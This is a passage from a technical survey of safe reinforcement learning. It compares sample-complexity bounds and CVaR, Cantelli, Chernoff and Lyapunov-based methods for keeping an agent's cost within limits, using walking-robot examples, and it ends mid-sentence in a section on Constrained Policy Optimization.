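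For safety during training, the usual measure is regret, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with always running the best safe policy. The main term of the bound for DOPE+ is $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$. Dividing it by $K$ and setting the result to $\varepsilon$ gives a number of episodes comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Constants and logarithms are left out of this table:

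| Which policies may exceed the cost limit | Episodes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Those in training, and the final one by up to $\varepsilon$ | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Those in training only | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\kappa^2)$ | Liu and colleagues |
| None | $S^2AH^5/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$ | Yu and colleagues |

Here $\kappa$ is the distance between the cost limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. It is never smaller than $\Delta$, the margin of the known baseline.

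The top row matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, so a constraint that the agent may break slightly adds almost nothing to the amount of data needed. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the amount is multiplied by $H^2/\kappa^2$. With 500 steps and a limit of 25, $\kappa$ is at most 25, so this factor is at least 400. If the agent must also stay within the limit during training, $\Delta$ replaces $\kappa$ and the amount is further multiplied by the number of states, $S$, which is a large increase in a problem with a million states.

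The extra factor of $S$ may not be necessary. Liu and colleagues' results match known lower bounds, but DOPE+ has a gap of about $H\sqrt S/\Delta$ between its regret bound and the best lower bound. An older algorithm has a worse regret bound than DOPE+ when $\Delta$ is large, even though it breaks the limit in training. Some of the differences between published bounds come from the quality of the proofs.

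Papers also differ in how they count violations. Yu and colleagues distinguish between a sum in which very safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones and a sum that includes only the amounts over the limit. If an algorithm alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 and the limit is 25, the first sum is zero and the second averages 12.5 per episode. Liu and colleagues use the first sum for training. Other results, such as those in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), assume a simulator that the agent can query in any state, so they don't need to consider harm during training.

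Earlier training in simulation can reduce the number of real episodes. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train an agent on many simulated tasks drawn from a distribution. The agent learns one policy that is safe in all of them and a collection of policies that are each good in some. On the real task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the most promising policy from the collection. It discards that policy if the measured reward or cost differs too much from the prediction. The number of samples then depends on how varied the tasks are instead of on the number of states and actions, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Simulated training helps little if the tasks vary widely in many respects.

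To run a mixture, the agent picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a mixture that picks the new policy 10% of the time can count as safe even if the new policy's own average cost is far above the limit.

### Safe on average or safe in every environment

Yu, As, Vignola and their colleagues give frequentist guarantees. These hold for every environment in a stated class, and the error probability comes from the randomness of the data and the algorithm. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee is Bayesian, so it holds on average over the environments in the belief.

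Suppose a designer believes that a factory floor has a 96% chance of being dry and a 4% chance of being oily. With a certain gait, a robot never falls on a dry floor but always falls on an oily one. The probability of a fall under this belief is 4%, so the gait satisfies a Bayesian limit of 5%, even though the robot will fall every time if the floor is oily. A frequentist method whose confidence set includes both floors rejects the gait until the data exclude the oily floor.

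The Bayesian approach has the advantage of using everything the designer knows. It weights a remote possibility by its probability, whereas a single remote possibility in a confidence set can be enough to rule out a policy. It also gives the probability of an accident given what we know, which an operator is likely to want. For a fleet of robots, the belief may describe real frequencies. If 4% of customers have oily floors, then 4% of the robots will fall, and the operator can decide whether that is acceptable.

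Checking a Bayesian guarantee also takes far fewer random models. If a policy chosen beforehand respects the limit in all 59 environments drawn from the belief, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it does so in at least 95% of environments, weighted by their probability. The number of environments needed is the same for one state variable or seven, but it would have to be larger if the algorithm had used the same environments to choose the policy. Vignola and colleagues contrast their work with methods of this type, which don't certify safety in one fixed environment that wasn't drawn from the belief. Covering that environment, whatever it is, takes 119 million models in the table above.

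The argument for the frequentist approach is that there is usually one robot and one floor, neither drawn from a distribution. The designer has to defend only the assumption that the floor is either dry or oily, not the number 0.04. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee is somewhere in between, because it requires no belief about which task will come up but assumes that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

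The frequentist guarantees also depend on numbers that are hard to justify, such as the norm bound $B$, which the designer has to supply. Data gathered in safe regions may not reveal that $B$ is too small. A designer who can't justify a belief about how a humanoid falls will probably also struggle to justify a bound on the roughness of its dynamics. The SafeMDP and SBSRL experiments used much narrower intervals or far fewer models than the proofs require, so neither kind of guarantee applies to them.

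## Estimating tail cost from trajectories with Chow and colleagues' method

The algorithms in the previous section keep expected cost within a limit, but they need a model of the environment and a policy or region already known to be safe. Chow and colleagues' algorithm, published as a preprint in 2015 and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2018, needs neither. It runs the current policy, adds up the cost of each episode, and adjusts the policy to bring either the CVaR or the probability of exceeding a limit down to the permitted value. However, it offers no safety guarantee for the policies it runs along the way.

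### Turning the tail average into an ordinary average

CVaR is awkward to optimise directly, because every change of policy also changes which episodes are in the tail. The minimum formula for CVaR given earlier, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, avoids this problem. CVaR is the smallest value, over all numbers $\nu$, of

$$H_\alpha(\nu) = \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big].$$

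VaR is a value of $\nu$ that attains this minimum. (Chow and colleagues' text once describes CVaR as the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of losses, but their formula gives the worst $1-\alpha$ share.)

The two gaits from the first section show how this works. The stumbling gait costs 20 in half of its episodes, and the falling gait costs 400 in one episode out of 40. All other episodes cost nothing. At level 0.95, $H_\alpha$ has these values:

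| $\nu$ | Stumbling gait | Falling gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | **200** |
| 10 | 110 | 205 |
| 20 | **20** | 210 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 |

The CVaR, in bold, is the lowest value in each column. So if $H_\alpha(\nu)$ is within the cost limit for even one $\nu$, the CVaR is too. An algorithm can treat $\nu$ as one more number to adjust, and a badly chosen $\nu$ only makes the constraint stricter than necessary.

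This is true of exact expectations, but with a small sample, the estimate is too low on average if the tester picks the best $\nu$ for the same episodes that measure the cost. With 20 episodes, the estimate at level 0.95 is the cost of the worst episode. For the falling gait, the estimate is 0 in about 60% of tests and 400 in the other 40%, which averages 159 instead of the correct 200. Taking $\nu$ from earlier episodes avoids this bias.

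### Three updates from one batch of episodes

The algorithm searches over policies that depend smoothly on a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. It combines reward and constraint in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\theta,\,\nu}\ \Big\{-\mathbb{E}_\theta[R] + \lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]-d\Big)\Big\}.$$

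The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily tail cost counts against reward. If it is too low, the best policy under that weighting exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the policy earns less reward than the limit allows. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for $N$ episodes and uses them for three updates. The step sizes $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ shrink as the round number $k$ grows. Suppose $\alpha = 0.95$, the cost limit is 25, $\nu$ is currently 30, and 80 of 1,000 episodes have a cost of 30 or more, with an average cost of 80 among those episodes.

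The update of $\nu$ estimates whether $\nu$ is at the right percentile:

$$\nu \leftarrow \nu - a_k\,\lambda\left(1-\frac{\text{share of episodes with } C_j \ge \nu}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

In the example, 8% of episodes reach $\nu$ instead of 5%, so $\nu$ rises.

The update of the policy estimates which change in $\theta$ would lower the Lagrangian:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{b_k}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\left(-R_j+\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\max(C_j-\nu,0)\right),\qquad g_j=\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_t).$$

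Moving $\theta$ in the direction of the vector $g_j$ makes the actions of episode $j$ more likely. The update moves $\theta$ in that direction after a good episode and in the opposite direction after a bad one. An episode with a cost of 130 adds a penalty of $100\lambda/0.05 = 2{,}000\lambda$, while one with a cost of 29 adds nothing. The transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they don't appear in $g_j$ and the algorithm doesn't need a model of them.

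The update of $\lambda$ estimates how far the tail cost is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + c_k\left(\nu+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(C_j-\nu,0)-d\right).$$

Here the estimate is $30 + 0.08\times 50/0.05 = 110$, far above 25, so the price goes up.

The three updates have to run at different speeds. The percentile depends on the policy, so $\nu$ has to settle faster than the policy changes, and the policy has to settle for one value of $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes much. Chow and colleagues therefore make $\nu$ the fastest and $\lambda$ the slowest. Their conditions require each sequence of step sizes to have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and the ratios $b_k/a_k$ and $c_k/b_k$ to go to zero. For example, $a_k = k^{-0.6}$, $b_k = k^{-0.8}$ and $c_k = k^{-1}$ satisfy these conditions. The step sizes separate slowly with these choices, since the one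 for $\nu$ is only about 16 times the one for $\lambda$ after a thousand rounds and about 250 times after a million.

### Convergence to a local optimum

Chow and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds goes to infinity, the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. The proof assumes that episodes have a maximum length and that at least one policy strictly satisfies the constraint. A locally optimal policy is one that no small permitted change in $\theta$ can improve, though a very different policy may be much better. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a stronger guarantee is hard to prove. The Lagrangian is generally not convex in the policy's parameters, so following its slope can end at any of several points. A closely related problem, finding the policy with the best trade-off between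 mean and variance, is NP-hard.

The theorem doesn't specify a number of episodes or an error probability. After any finite number of rounds, the current policy may still break the limit, so someone has to test it on new episodes like any other candidate.

It also says nothing about the policies that run before convergence, and the algorithm's design makes violations likely. If $\lambda$ starts near zero, the agent first learns to collect reward with little regard for cost, and $\lambda$ rises only when the estimated tail cost is above the limit. The algorithm thus learns the right price largely by breaking the limit. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot each correction would follow a batch of damaging episodes. (Chow and other colleagues later addressed safety during training with a method based on Lyapunov functions, which limits expected cost.)

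### How many episodes reach the tail

A batch of 1,000 episodes has on average 50 in the tail at level 0.95 but only one at level 0.999. Because $\nu$ comes from earlier batches, the number of episodes above it varies, and at level 0.999 even a perfectly accurate $\nu$ leaves 37% of batches with none. In those batches the tail part of the policy update is zero, so the update carries no information about the tail. In the others, the update multiplies each episode's excess over $\nu$ by 1,000 before averaging, which changes the policy sharply.

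Getting 50 tail episodes at level 0.999 takes 50,000 episodes. For a robot with ten-second episodes, that is almost six days of running for each update, compared with just under three hours at level 0.95.

Even 1,000 episodes at level 0.95 give only a rough estimate of CVaR. The falling gait falls about 25 times, give or take five, and each fall adds 8 to the estimate, so the estimate is about 200 with a standard error of 40. Prashanth and Fu noted in their survey that the field still needed a CVaR estimator with lower variance.

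### A cost budget in the state

A policy that reacts only to the robot's joint angles and speed can't control tail cost very well. A robot that has already stumbled for 18 steps in an episode may need to take more care than one that hasn't stumbled at all, even if their bodies are in the same position. Earlier work that Chow and colleagues cite shows that the best policy under a CVaR constraint needs only the time, the current state and the cost so far as inputs.

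Their second family of algorithms therefore adds a budget to the state. The budget starts at $\nu$, and each step's cost reduces it. At the end of the episode, the agent incurs a penalty of $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ for every unit by which it exceeded the budget. The total cost of an episode then has the same form as the Lagrangian, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods apply.

These are actor-critic algorithms. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned function that predicts the total cost still to come from the current state and budget. The algorithm compares the critic's predictions before and after each step, so it can improve the policy without waiting for $N$ whole episodes. This reduces the noise that builds up over long episodes, but errors in the critic affect the policy. One version adjusts $\nu$ at every step by comparing the critic's predictions for starting budgets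 slightly above and slightly below $\nu$. The other adjusts $\nu$ at the end of each episode, based on whether the agent used up the budget.

The convergence proof for these versions assumes that the critic's error disappears and that the agent's states come from a distribution weighted towards the start of the episode. Running the policy doesn't produce this distribution, and Chow and colleagues leave a proof for states sampled by running the policy to future work.

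The chance-constrained version is simpler because it needs no $\nu$. The budget starts at the cost limit, and the agent incurs a fixed penalty $\lambda$ if it uses up the budget. $\lambda$ is updated by comparing the share of episodes that reach the limit with the permitted share, so the estimate is just a count of failures. With a limit of 25, an episode that costs 26 affects the policy as much as one that costs 400, and an episode that costs 24 isn't counted.

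### The buyer who waits

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on a buyer who has up to 20 steps to make a purchase. At each step, the price doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. The buyer can accept the price or pay a fee of 0.1 to wait, and later payments are discounted by 5% per step. The buyer wants to minimise the cost, and the constraint requires either the CVaR or the VaR of that same cost to be at most 3 at level 0.95. Chow and colleagues used $N = 500{,}000$ sample episodes, which leaves 25,000 in the tail, and then ran each finished policy for 10,000 episodes.

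| Algorithm | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, VaR limit | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, VaR limit | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

In the last row, the policy meets its limit with a VaR of 2.300, but the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes is 4.006. That is higher than the 3.331 of the actor-critic with no constraint, and the mean cost is higher too. A VaR limit doesn't prevent this, though it doesn't always happen, since the policy gradient version ended with a CVaR of 2.058.

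With the CVaR limit, the policy gradient lowered the tail cost from 4.464 to 2.000 and raised the mean cost by 70%. The tail cost ended well below the limit of 3, which Chow and colleagues attribute to a local optimum. That optimum is probably to avoid risky prices by hardly ever buying, and the actor-critic with the CVaR limit probably learned to do the same. A buyer who waits forever pays discounted fees of $0.1/0.05 = 2.000$, which equals the policy gradient's VaR and CVaR in the table. Twenty waiting fees come to 1.283, which equals the actor-critic's VaR. Under the paper's rules, a buyer who waits until the last step must still buy, so the simulation may have left that purchase out.

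Chow and colleagues suggest using the unused allowance by combining the cautious policy with the unconstrained one. If the agent picks one of the two at random for each episode, the CVaR of the combination is at least the weighted average of the two CVaRs. The unconstrained policy gradient could therefore run in at most 41% of episodes, so the mean cost would be at least 1.66. The actor-critic with the CVaR limit already has a lower mean cost, 1.326.

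A second experiment simulated visitors to a company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps, and the constraint was meant to keep the average for the worst 5% of visitors at or above 0.12 discounted clicks. With the constraint, the policy gradient's average number of clicks fell from 0.396 to 0.287, and its reported CVaR rose from 0.037 to 0.126. But 0.126 can't be the average for the worst 5%. Each click counts for at least 0.75 after discounting, so if the mean is 0.287, at least 60% of visitors never click, and the worst 5% average zero. The reported values fit the average over the *lowest 95%* of visitors, as though the level had been 0.05 instead of 0.95. The experiment shows that the constraint spread clicks over more visitors, but provides no evidence about a 5% tail.

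### Learning from the other 95% of episodes

Much of the later work tries to waste fewer episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) studies algorithms that optimise CVaR and learn only from the worst episodes in each batch. With a 5% tail, such an algorithm needs about 20 times as many episodes as one that optimises the average.

Greenberg and colleagues also describe a worse problem, which they call blindness to success. In their maze, the short route to the goal passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes away 32 points on average, while a longer route avoids the guard. Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these have the same low return. The worst 5% of episodes then have identical returns, which give the algorithm no information about which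 actions were better. An episode that reaches the goal by the safe route isn't among the worst 5%, so the algorithm may never learn from it. Greenberg and colleagues show that if the worst quarter of episodes have equal returns and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of overcoming this problem within a million updates is below one in ten million.

Chow and colleagues' algorithm is less exposed to this problem because the reward part of its policy update uses every episode, but the constraint part can still stall. If a robot spends all 500 steps on the floor in more than 5% of its episodes, $\nu$ settles near 500 and there is hardly any cost above $\nu$ to learn from, even though $\lambda$ keeps rising.

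Greenberg and colleagues address this by training on all episodes at first and gradually narrowing to the worst ones, while running more episodes under difficult conditions. For a 5% tail, the variance of the policy update would fall by at least a factor of 20 if every episode came from the tail. Sampling this way requires control over conditions such as the guard's presence, which is usually possible in a simulator but often not in a real environment.

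Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep all episodes and cap the returns of the good ones. In terms of cost, they replace $C$ by $\max(C,\nu)$, so every episode with a cost below $\nu$ is treated as having cost $\nu$. They prove that minimising the average capped cost gives the policy with the lowest CVaR if $\nu$ is the VaR of that policy. Since $\max(C,\nu) = \nu + \max(C-\nu,0)$, the objective is Rockafellar and Uryasev's excess plus a constant. The advantage is that the learning procedure can use the capped episodes to learn which states lead to acceptable outcomes.

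On a harder version of the guarded maze, all six training runs with capping found the safe route. A standard algorithm that used only the worst 5% found it in two of six runs, and the original method for CVaR never reached the goal. The results depended heavily on the lowest value allowed for the cap. In a lunar landing task, training an ordinary policy first gave the right value but took an extra 400,000 steps.

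In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) instead give every episode some weight according to its rank, with more for the bad ones. In simulated navigation tasks with a limit on cost, this earned more reward at the permitted cost than weighting all episodes equally. But the agent then no longer optimises a CVaR at a stated level.

Some methods estimate the tail by assuming a shape for the cost distribution. *Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic*, discussed in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), assumes a normal distribution and calculates CVaR from the mean and variance. This assumption does the most harm where rare, large costs matter. For the falling gait, it would give a CVaR of 139 instead of 200 at level 0.95, and 176 instead of 400 at level 0.99.

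### A bound from the mean and variance

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) also uses only the mean and variance but assumes no particular distribution. The first version, from January, was titled *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*. Tangri and Calliess object that Chow and colleagues' method gives no guarantee during training, and that estimates based on counting violations or averaging the tail become unstable when the permitted probability is small.

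Their starting point is Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's. For a cost with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a limit $d$ above the mean,

$$\Pr(C \ge d) \ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

Setting the right side to at most $1-\alpha$ and rearranging gives a constraint that no longer mentions a tail:

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}\ \le\ d.$$

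At level 0.95, the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations must be within the limit. Any policy that passes also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and therefore the VaR constraint. Every episode contributes to the estimate, so one that comes close to the limit now provides a warning.

To include the variance in an ordinary learning algorithm, Tangri and Calliess split the squared episode cost into contributions from single steps. Without discounting,

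$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the cost before step $t$. A step of cost 1 contributes 1 if it is the first such step in an episode and 39 if it is the twentieth. The policy therefore needs to know the cost so far, just as it does in Chow and colleagues' actor-critic.

Each update keeps the new policy close to the old one, as in constrained policy optimisation, and Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one update can violate the constraint. The bound is loose because it multiplies the largest expected difference in cost at any state by a factor of about 1,400, for a discount of 0.99 and a typical limit on the size of the update. It also assumes exact expectations, so it doesn't account for the error from estimating costs with a finite batch. If no permitted update can satisfy the constraint, the algorithm temporarily stops optimising reward and reduces the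 violation instead.

The January version tests the method on a small grid covered in snow and ice. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, with a 10% chance of a slip that adds 10, so its average cost is 1.5. The limit on the 95th percentile of total cost was 15. Six snow tiles cost 12. Six ice tiles cost only 9 on average, but they have an 11% chance of two or more slips, which bring the total to at least 23. An unconstrained algorithm and constrained policy optimisation both learned to cross the ice. A method that puts a Lagrange multiplier on CVaR met the limit on average but still had violations. Only Tangri and Calliess's method switched entirely to the snow.

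In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run but could drain its battery in no more than 10% of episodes. With a large battery, the new method never drained it during training. With a small battery, where the robot started out unsafe, it was the only method that brought battery use under control and performed competitively. The September version, which calls the method Canary, reports that it was the only one to satisfy the VaR limit reliably in all three test environments.

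A policy that is allowed to fail in 10% of episodes but never fails has probably given up some reward. The stumbling gait shows how strict the bound can be. It never costs more than 20, but its mean and standard deviation are both 10, so Cantelli's inequality only guarantees that its cost exceeds a limit of 25 in at most 31% of episodes. The method would therefore reject it at level 0.95.

Battery use also suits this approach especially well, because every step uses some energy and ordinary episodes therefore show how close the robot comes to the limit. But in a batch of 20 episodes, the falling gait has a 60% chance of no falls. The estimated mean and standard deviation are then both zero, and the policy passes the test even though its true bound is 282.

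### A Chernoff bound on the tail

In the same year as their paper on safe exploration, Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, proposed another way to limit the tail. They minimise

$$\inf_{\eta>0}\ \eta\left(\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{C/\eta}\big]+\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The exponential gives large costs much more weight than small ones, and $\eta$ sets how much more. The probability that an episode's cost reaches or exceeds this bound is at most $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the bound is the expected cost, which ignores risk, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the worst possible cost. The bound is never below the CVaR.

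For the two gaits, the measures and bounds at level 0.95 are:

| | Stumbling gait | Falling gait |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 20 | 0 |
| CVaR | 20 | 200 |
| CVaR if costs were normally distributed | 31 | 139 |
| Chernoff bound | 20 | 360 |
| Cantelli bound | 54 | 282 |

With a limit of 25, the Chernoff bound accepts the stumbling gait and rejects the falling one, as CVaR does. It does this by using the whole distribution instead of two summary numbers. But the bound would be hard to estimate from episodes, because the rare, high-cost ones dominate the average of $e^{C/\eta}$.

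Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities, so their method doesn't need to sample episodes. Finding the best policy for each value of $\eta$ is then a standard planning problem, and their algorithm tries values until it is within a chosen accuracy of the best bound. On average, this took about ten times as long as ordinary planning.

Chow and colleagues applied the method to air travel in the United States, with 124,791 combinations of state and action. For a trip from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Puerto Rico, one plan took 12 hours 21 minutes on average but had an 8% chance of lasting 22 hours. Another had a 99% chance of taking less than 16 hours 19 minutes. The model can calculate the chance of a combination of delays that no passenger has yet experienced, which counting bad trips cannot do.

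Moldovan and Abbeel took the transition probabilities from flight records for February 2011, keeping any group of similar flights with at least seven records. If all seven flights in a group were punctual, the true delay rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. The 99% guarantee therefore applies to the model, and the real probability could be considerably lower for routes with few records.

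## Predicting the next policy's cost from the current policy's data

Chow and colleagues' tail-cost algorithm estimates a new policy's cost by running it, so it can correct a harmful policy only after the harm has occurred. To keep every policy in training within the limit, an algorithm has to predict a candidate policy's cost before running it, using data from the current policy.

Suppose the walking robot has completed 200 episodes with its current gait, at an average cost of 18 against a limit of 25, and the learning algorithm proposes a slightly longer stride. None of the 200 episodes contains that stride, but they do show which states the robot passes through and how much cost usually follows each of them. A prediction from these data can go wrong in two ways. The longer stride may cause more stumbles in familiar states, and it may take the robot into states that the current gait never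 reaches. The methods below keep each change to the policy small enough to limit both errors. (Another approach, reweighting the old episodes, is the subject of the next section.)

### A budget for every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that is already within the cost limit. Let $V_B(s)$ be the baseline's expected future cost from state $s$, and $T_B(s)$ the expected number of steps it has left. The baseline doesn't use its whole budget, and the simplest version of the method spreads the unused part evenly over the episode, which gives an allowance per step of

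$$b = \frac{d - V_B(s_0)}{T_B(s_0)} .$$

With a limit of 10, a baseline cost of 4 and 100 steps, $b = (10-4)/100 = 0.06$. Adding the allowance to the baseline's future cost gives a budget for each state:

$$L(s) = V_B(s) + b\,T_B(s) .$$

At the start, the budget is $4 + 0.06\times 100 = 10$, exactly the limit. A new policy $\pi$ is acceptable if, in every state, its choice of action raises the expected budget of the next state $s'$ by at most $b$ compared with the baseline's choice:

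$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[L(s')] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_B}[L(s')] + b .$$

This is enough because, under the baseline, $L(s)$ equals the cost of the current step plus $b$ plus the expected budget of the next state. For an acceptable policy, therefore, the cost of the current step plus the expected budget of the next state is at most $L(s)$. The same holds at every later step until the episode ends, so adding up the steps shows that the policy's expected episode cost is at most $L(s_0) = 10$. Control theorists call a function like $L$ a Lyapunov function, after a method that proves a system stable by finding a quantity, such as energy, that never increases as the system runs.

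Suppose the robot is halfway through an episode, and the baseline's next action would leave it with an expected future cost of 2 and 50 steps to go. The budget after that action would be $2 + 0.06\times 50 = 5$, so the new policy's choice is allowed to lead to an expected budget of at most $5 + 0.06 = 5.06$.

| Action | Future cost afterwards | Steps left | Budget $L$ | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
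| Baseline's action | 2.00 | 50 | 5.00 | Yes |
| Slightly longer stride | 2.05 | 50 | 5.05 | Yes |
| Shortcut over rough ground | 2.60 | 40 | 5.00 | Yes |
| Running | 2.60 | 50 | 5.60 | In at most one case out of ten |

The shortcut adds as much future cost as running does, but it saves ten steps and the allowances for those steps. Running exceeds the baseline's budget by 0.6, so the policy can run with probability 0.1 if it otherwise follows the baseline. The future costs in the table are all calculated as if the baseline takes over after this one action. Because the baseline is the current policy, an algorithm can estimate these costs from the current policy's data.

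The new policy then becomes the baseline and the calculation starts again. If its cost is 7 and it still takes 100 steps, the next allowance is 0.03. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence stays within the limit and does at least as well at the task as the one before. They also prove that the sequence can reach the best policy only if the baseline is already close to it, which is hard to check without knowing the best policy.

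When the model is known, the allowances can instead be chosen to maximize their sum, which puts the whole budget into the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline reaches that state once in a hundred episodes, the allowance there is $6/0.01 = 600$, and the policy can do almost anything in that state. Everywhere else the allowance is zero, so the policy must not raise the cost at all.

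The safety proof needs the exact values of $V_B$ and $T_B$ in every state. When the model is unknown, two neural networks estimate them, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. If the baseline's true cost is 6 but the estimate is 4, the allowance is still 0.06, and a policy that uses all of it can have a true cost of 12. The estimates are also likely to be worst in states the baseline rarely visits, where a new policy may spend more time.

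### Crossing a grid of obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent had to reach a destination in as few moves as possible. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction, and each step on an obstacle had a cost of 1.

In the first experiments, the algorithms had the true transition probabilities, and the share of obstacles varied from 0 to 50%. The algorithm described above always found a policy that stayed within the limit and performed well. Older methods that replace the constraint with a stricter, simpler one also stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the baseline. Lagrangian training usually came close to the best possible reward but began to exceed the limit as the obstacles became denser.

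They then removed the transition probabilities and let the agent learn from experience, with limits of 1 and 5. Learning began from a randomised policy, which made the task harder and meant the agent lacked the safe baseline that the theory assumes. Once the Lyapunov algorithms found a safe policy, all later policies were also safe, and in some cases they got about as much reward as unconstrained learning. Lagrangian training broke the limit more often and frequently got less reward, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. These results support the claim that safety carries over from one policy to the next, but the grid has only 625 squares, so the agent could visit each one many times.

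### Continuous actions and "near-constraint satisfaction"

A robot's joint commands are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and actions to check. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method in two ways.

One version checks an average of the condition over states from the current policy's episodes, instead of checking every state. The other adds a final layer to the policy that corrects each action. Let $g$ be the slope of the budget with respect to the action, measured at the baseline's action. If the policy proposes $a$ and the baseline would choose $a_B$, the layer outputs

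$$a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g\cdot(a-a_B)-b}{g\cdot g}\Big),$$

which is the closest action to $a$ that meets the condition if the budget changes linearly. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would push the action further over the limit.) For example, the baseline walks at 1 metre a second, the policy proposes 1.5, and each extra metre a second raises the budget by 0.2. The proposal would raise it by 0.1. With an allowance of 0.06, $\lambda$ is 1 and the layer reduces the speed to 1.3, which uses up the allowance exactly.

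Chow and colleagues promise only "near-constraint satisfaction" for every update, and they explicitly exclude errors in the neural networks' estimates from their claim of safety throughout training. Both versions also treat curved functions as straight lines, and the first allows violations in some states if other states make up for them. As a safeguard, the algorithm switches to reducing cost when a policy exceeds the limit, but only after that policy has run.

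In simulated locomotion and collection tasks, both versions quickly brought the cost below the limit, while under Lagrangian training it hovered around the limit. Versions that reused data from older policies usually learned faster but controlled the cost less tightly. The paper attributes the looser control to the mismatch between the states the old policies visited and those the current policy visits.

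In a harder test, a simulated robot had to drive to a goal while keeping the total energy of its collisions below a limit. Every algorithm, including the Lyapunov ones, ended training above this limit. The paper attributes this to estimation error, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict. The Lyapunov versions still reached the goal more often than the alternatives before exceeding the limit. One of the trained policies then drove a real Fetch robot for 500 metres through an occupied office, in five repetitions of 12 trips. It avoided walls and pedestrians, and sometimes stayed still when there was no clear path. Even if none of those 60 trips involved a collision, the zero-failure rule would only bound the collision rate below about 5% per trip, and repeating the same 12 trips makes the evidence weaker.

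### The overshoot bound of Constrained Policy Optimization

The averaged Lyapunov condition turns out to be nearly the same as the constraint in an earlier algorithm, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed from a different argument. Their algorithm, CPO, uses discounted costs. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. For any new policy $\pi'$, the difference in expected cost is exactly

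$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

The average over states $s$ that the *new* policy visits is hard to estimate because the data contain only states that the old policy visited. CPO averages over the old policy's states instead. This causes hardly any error when the policy changes very little, because the two policies then visit nearly the same states.

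For larger changes, the size of the error depends on how far the policies differ. CPO measures this by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. Let $\rho$ be the largest average KL divergence that one update may cause. (The paper calls it $\delta$.) If a joint command has normally distributed noise, a KL divergence of 0.01 corresponds to moving its mean by 14% of the noise's standard deviation. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update that meets the substitute constraint,

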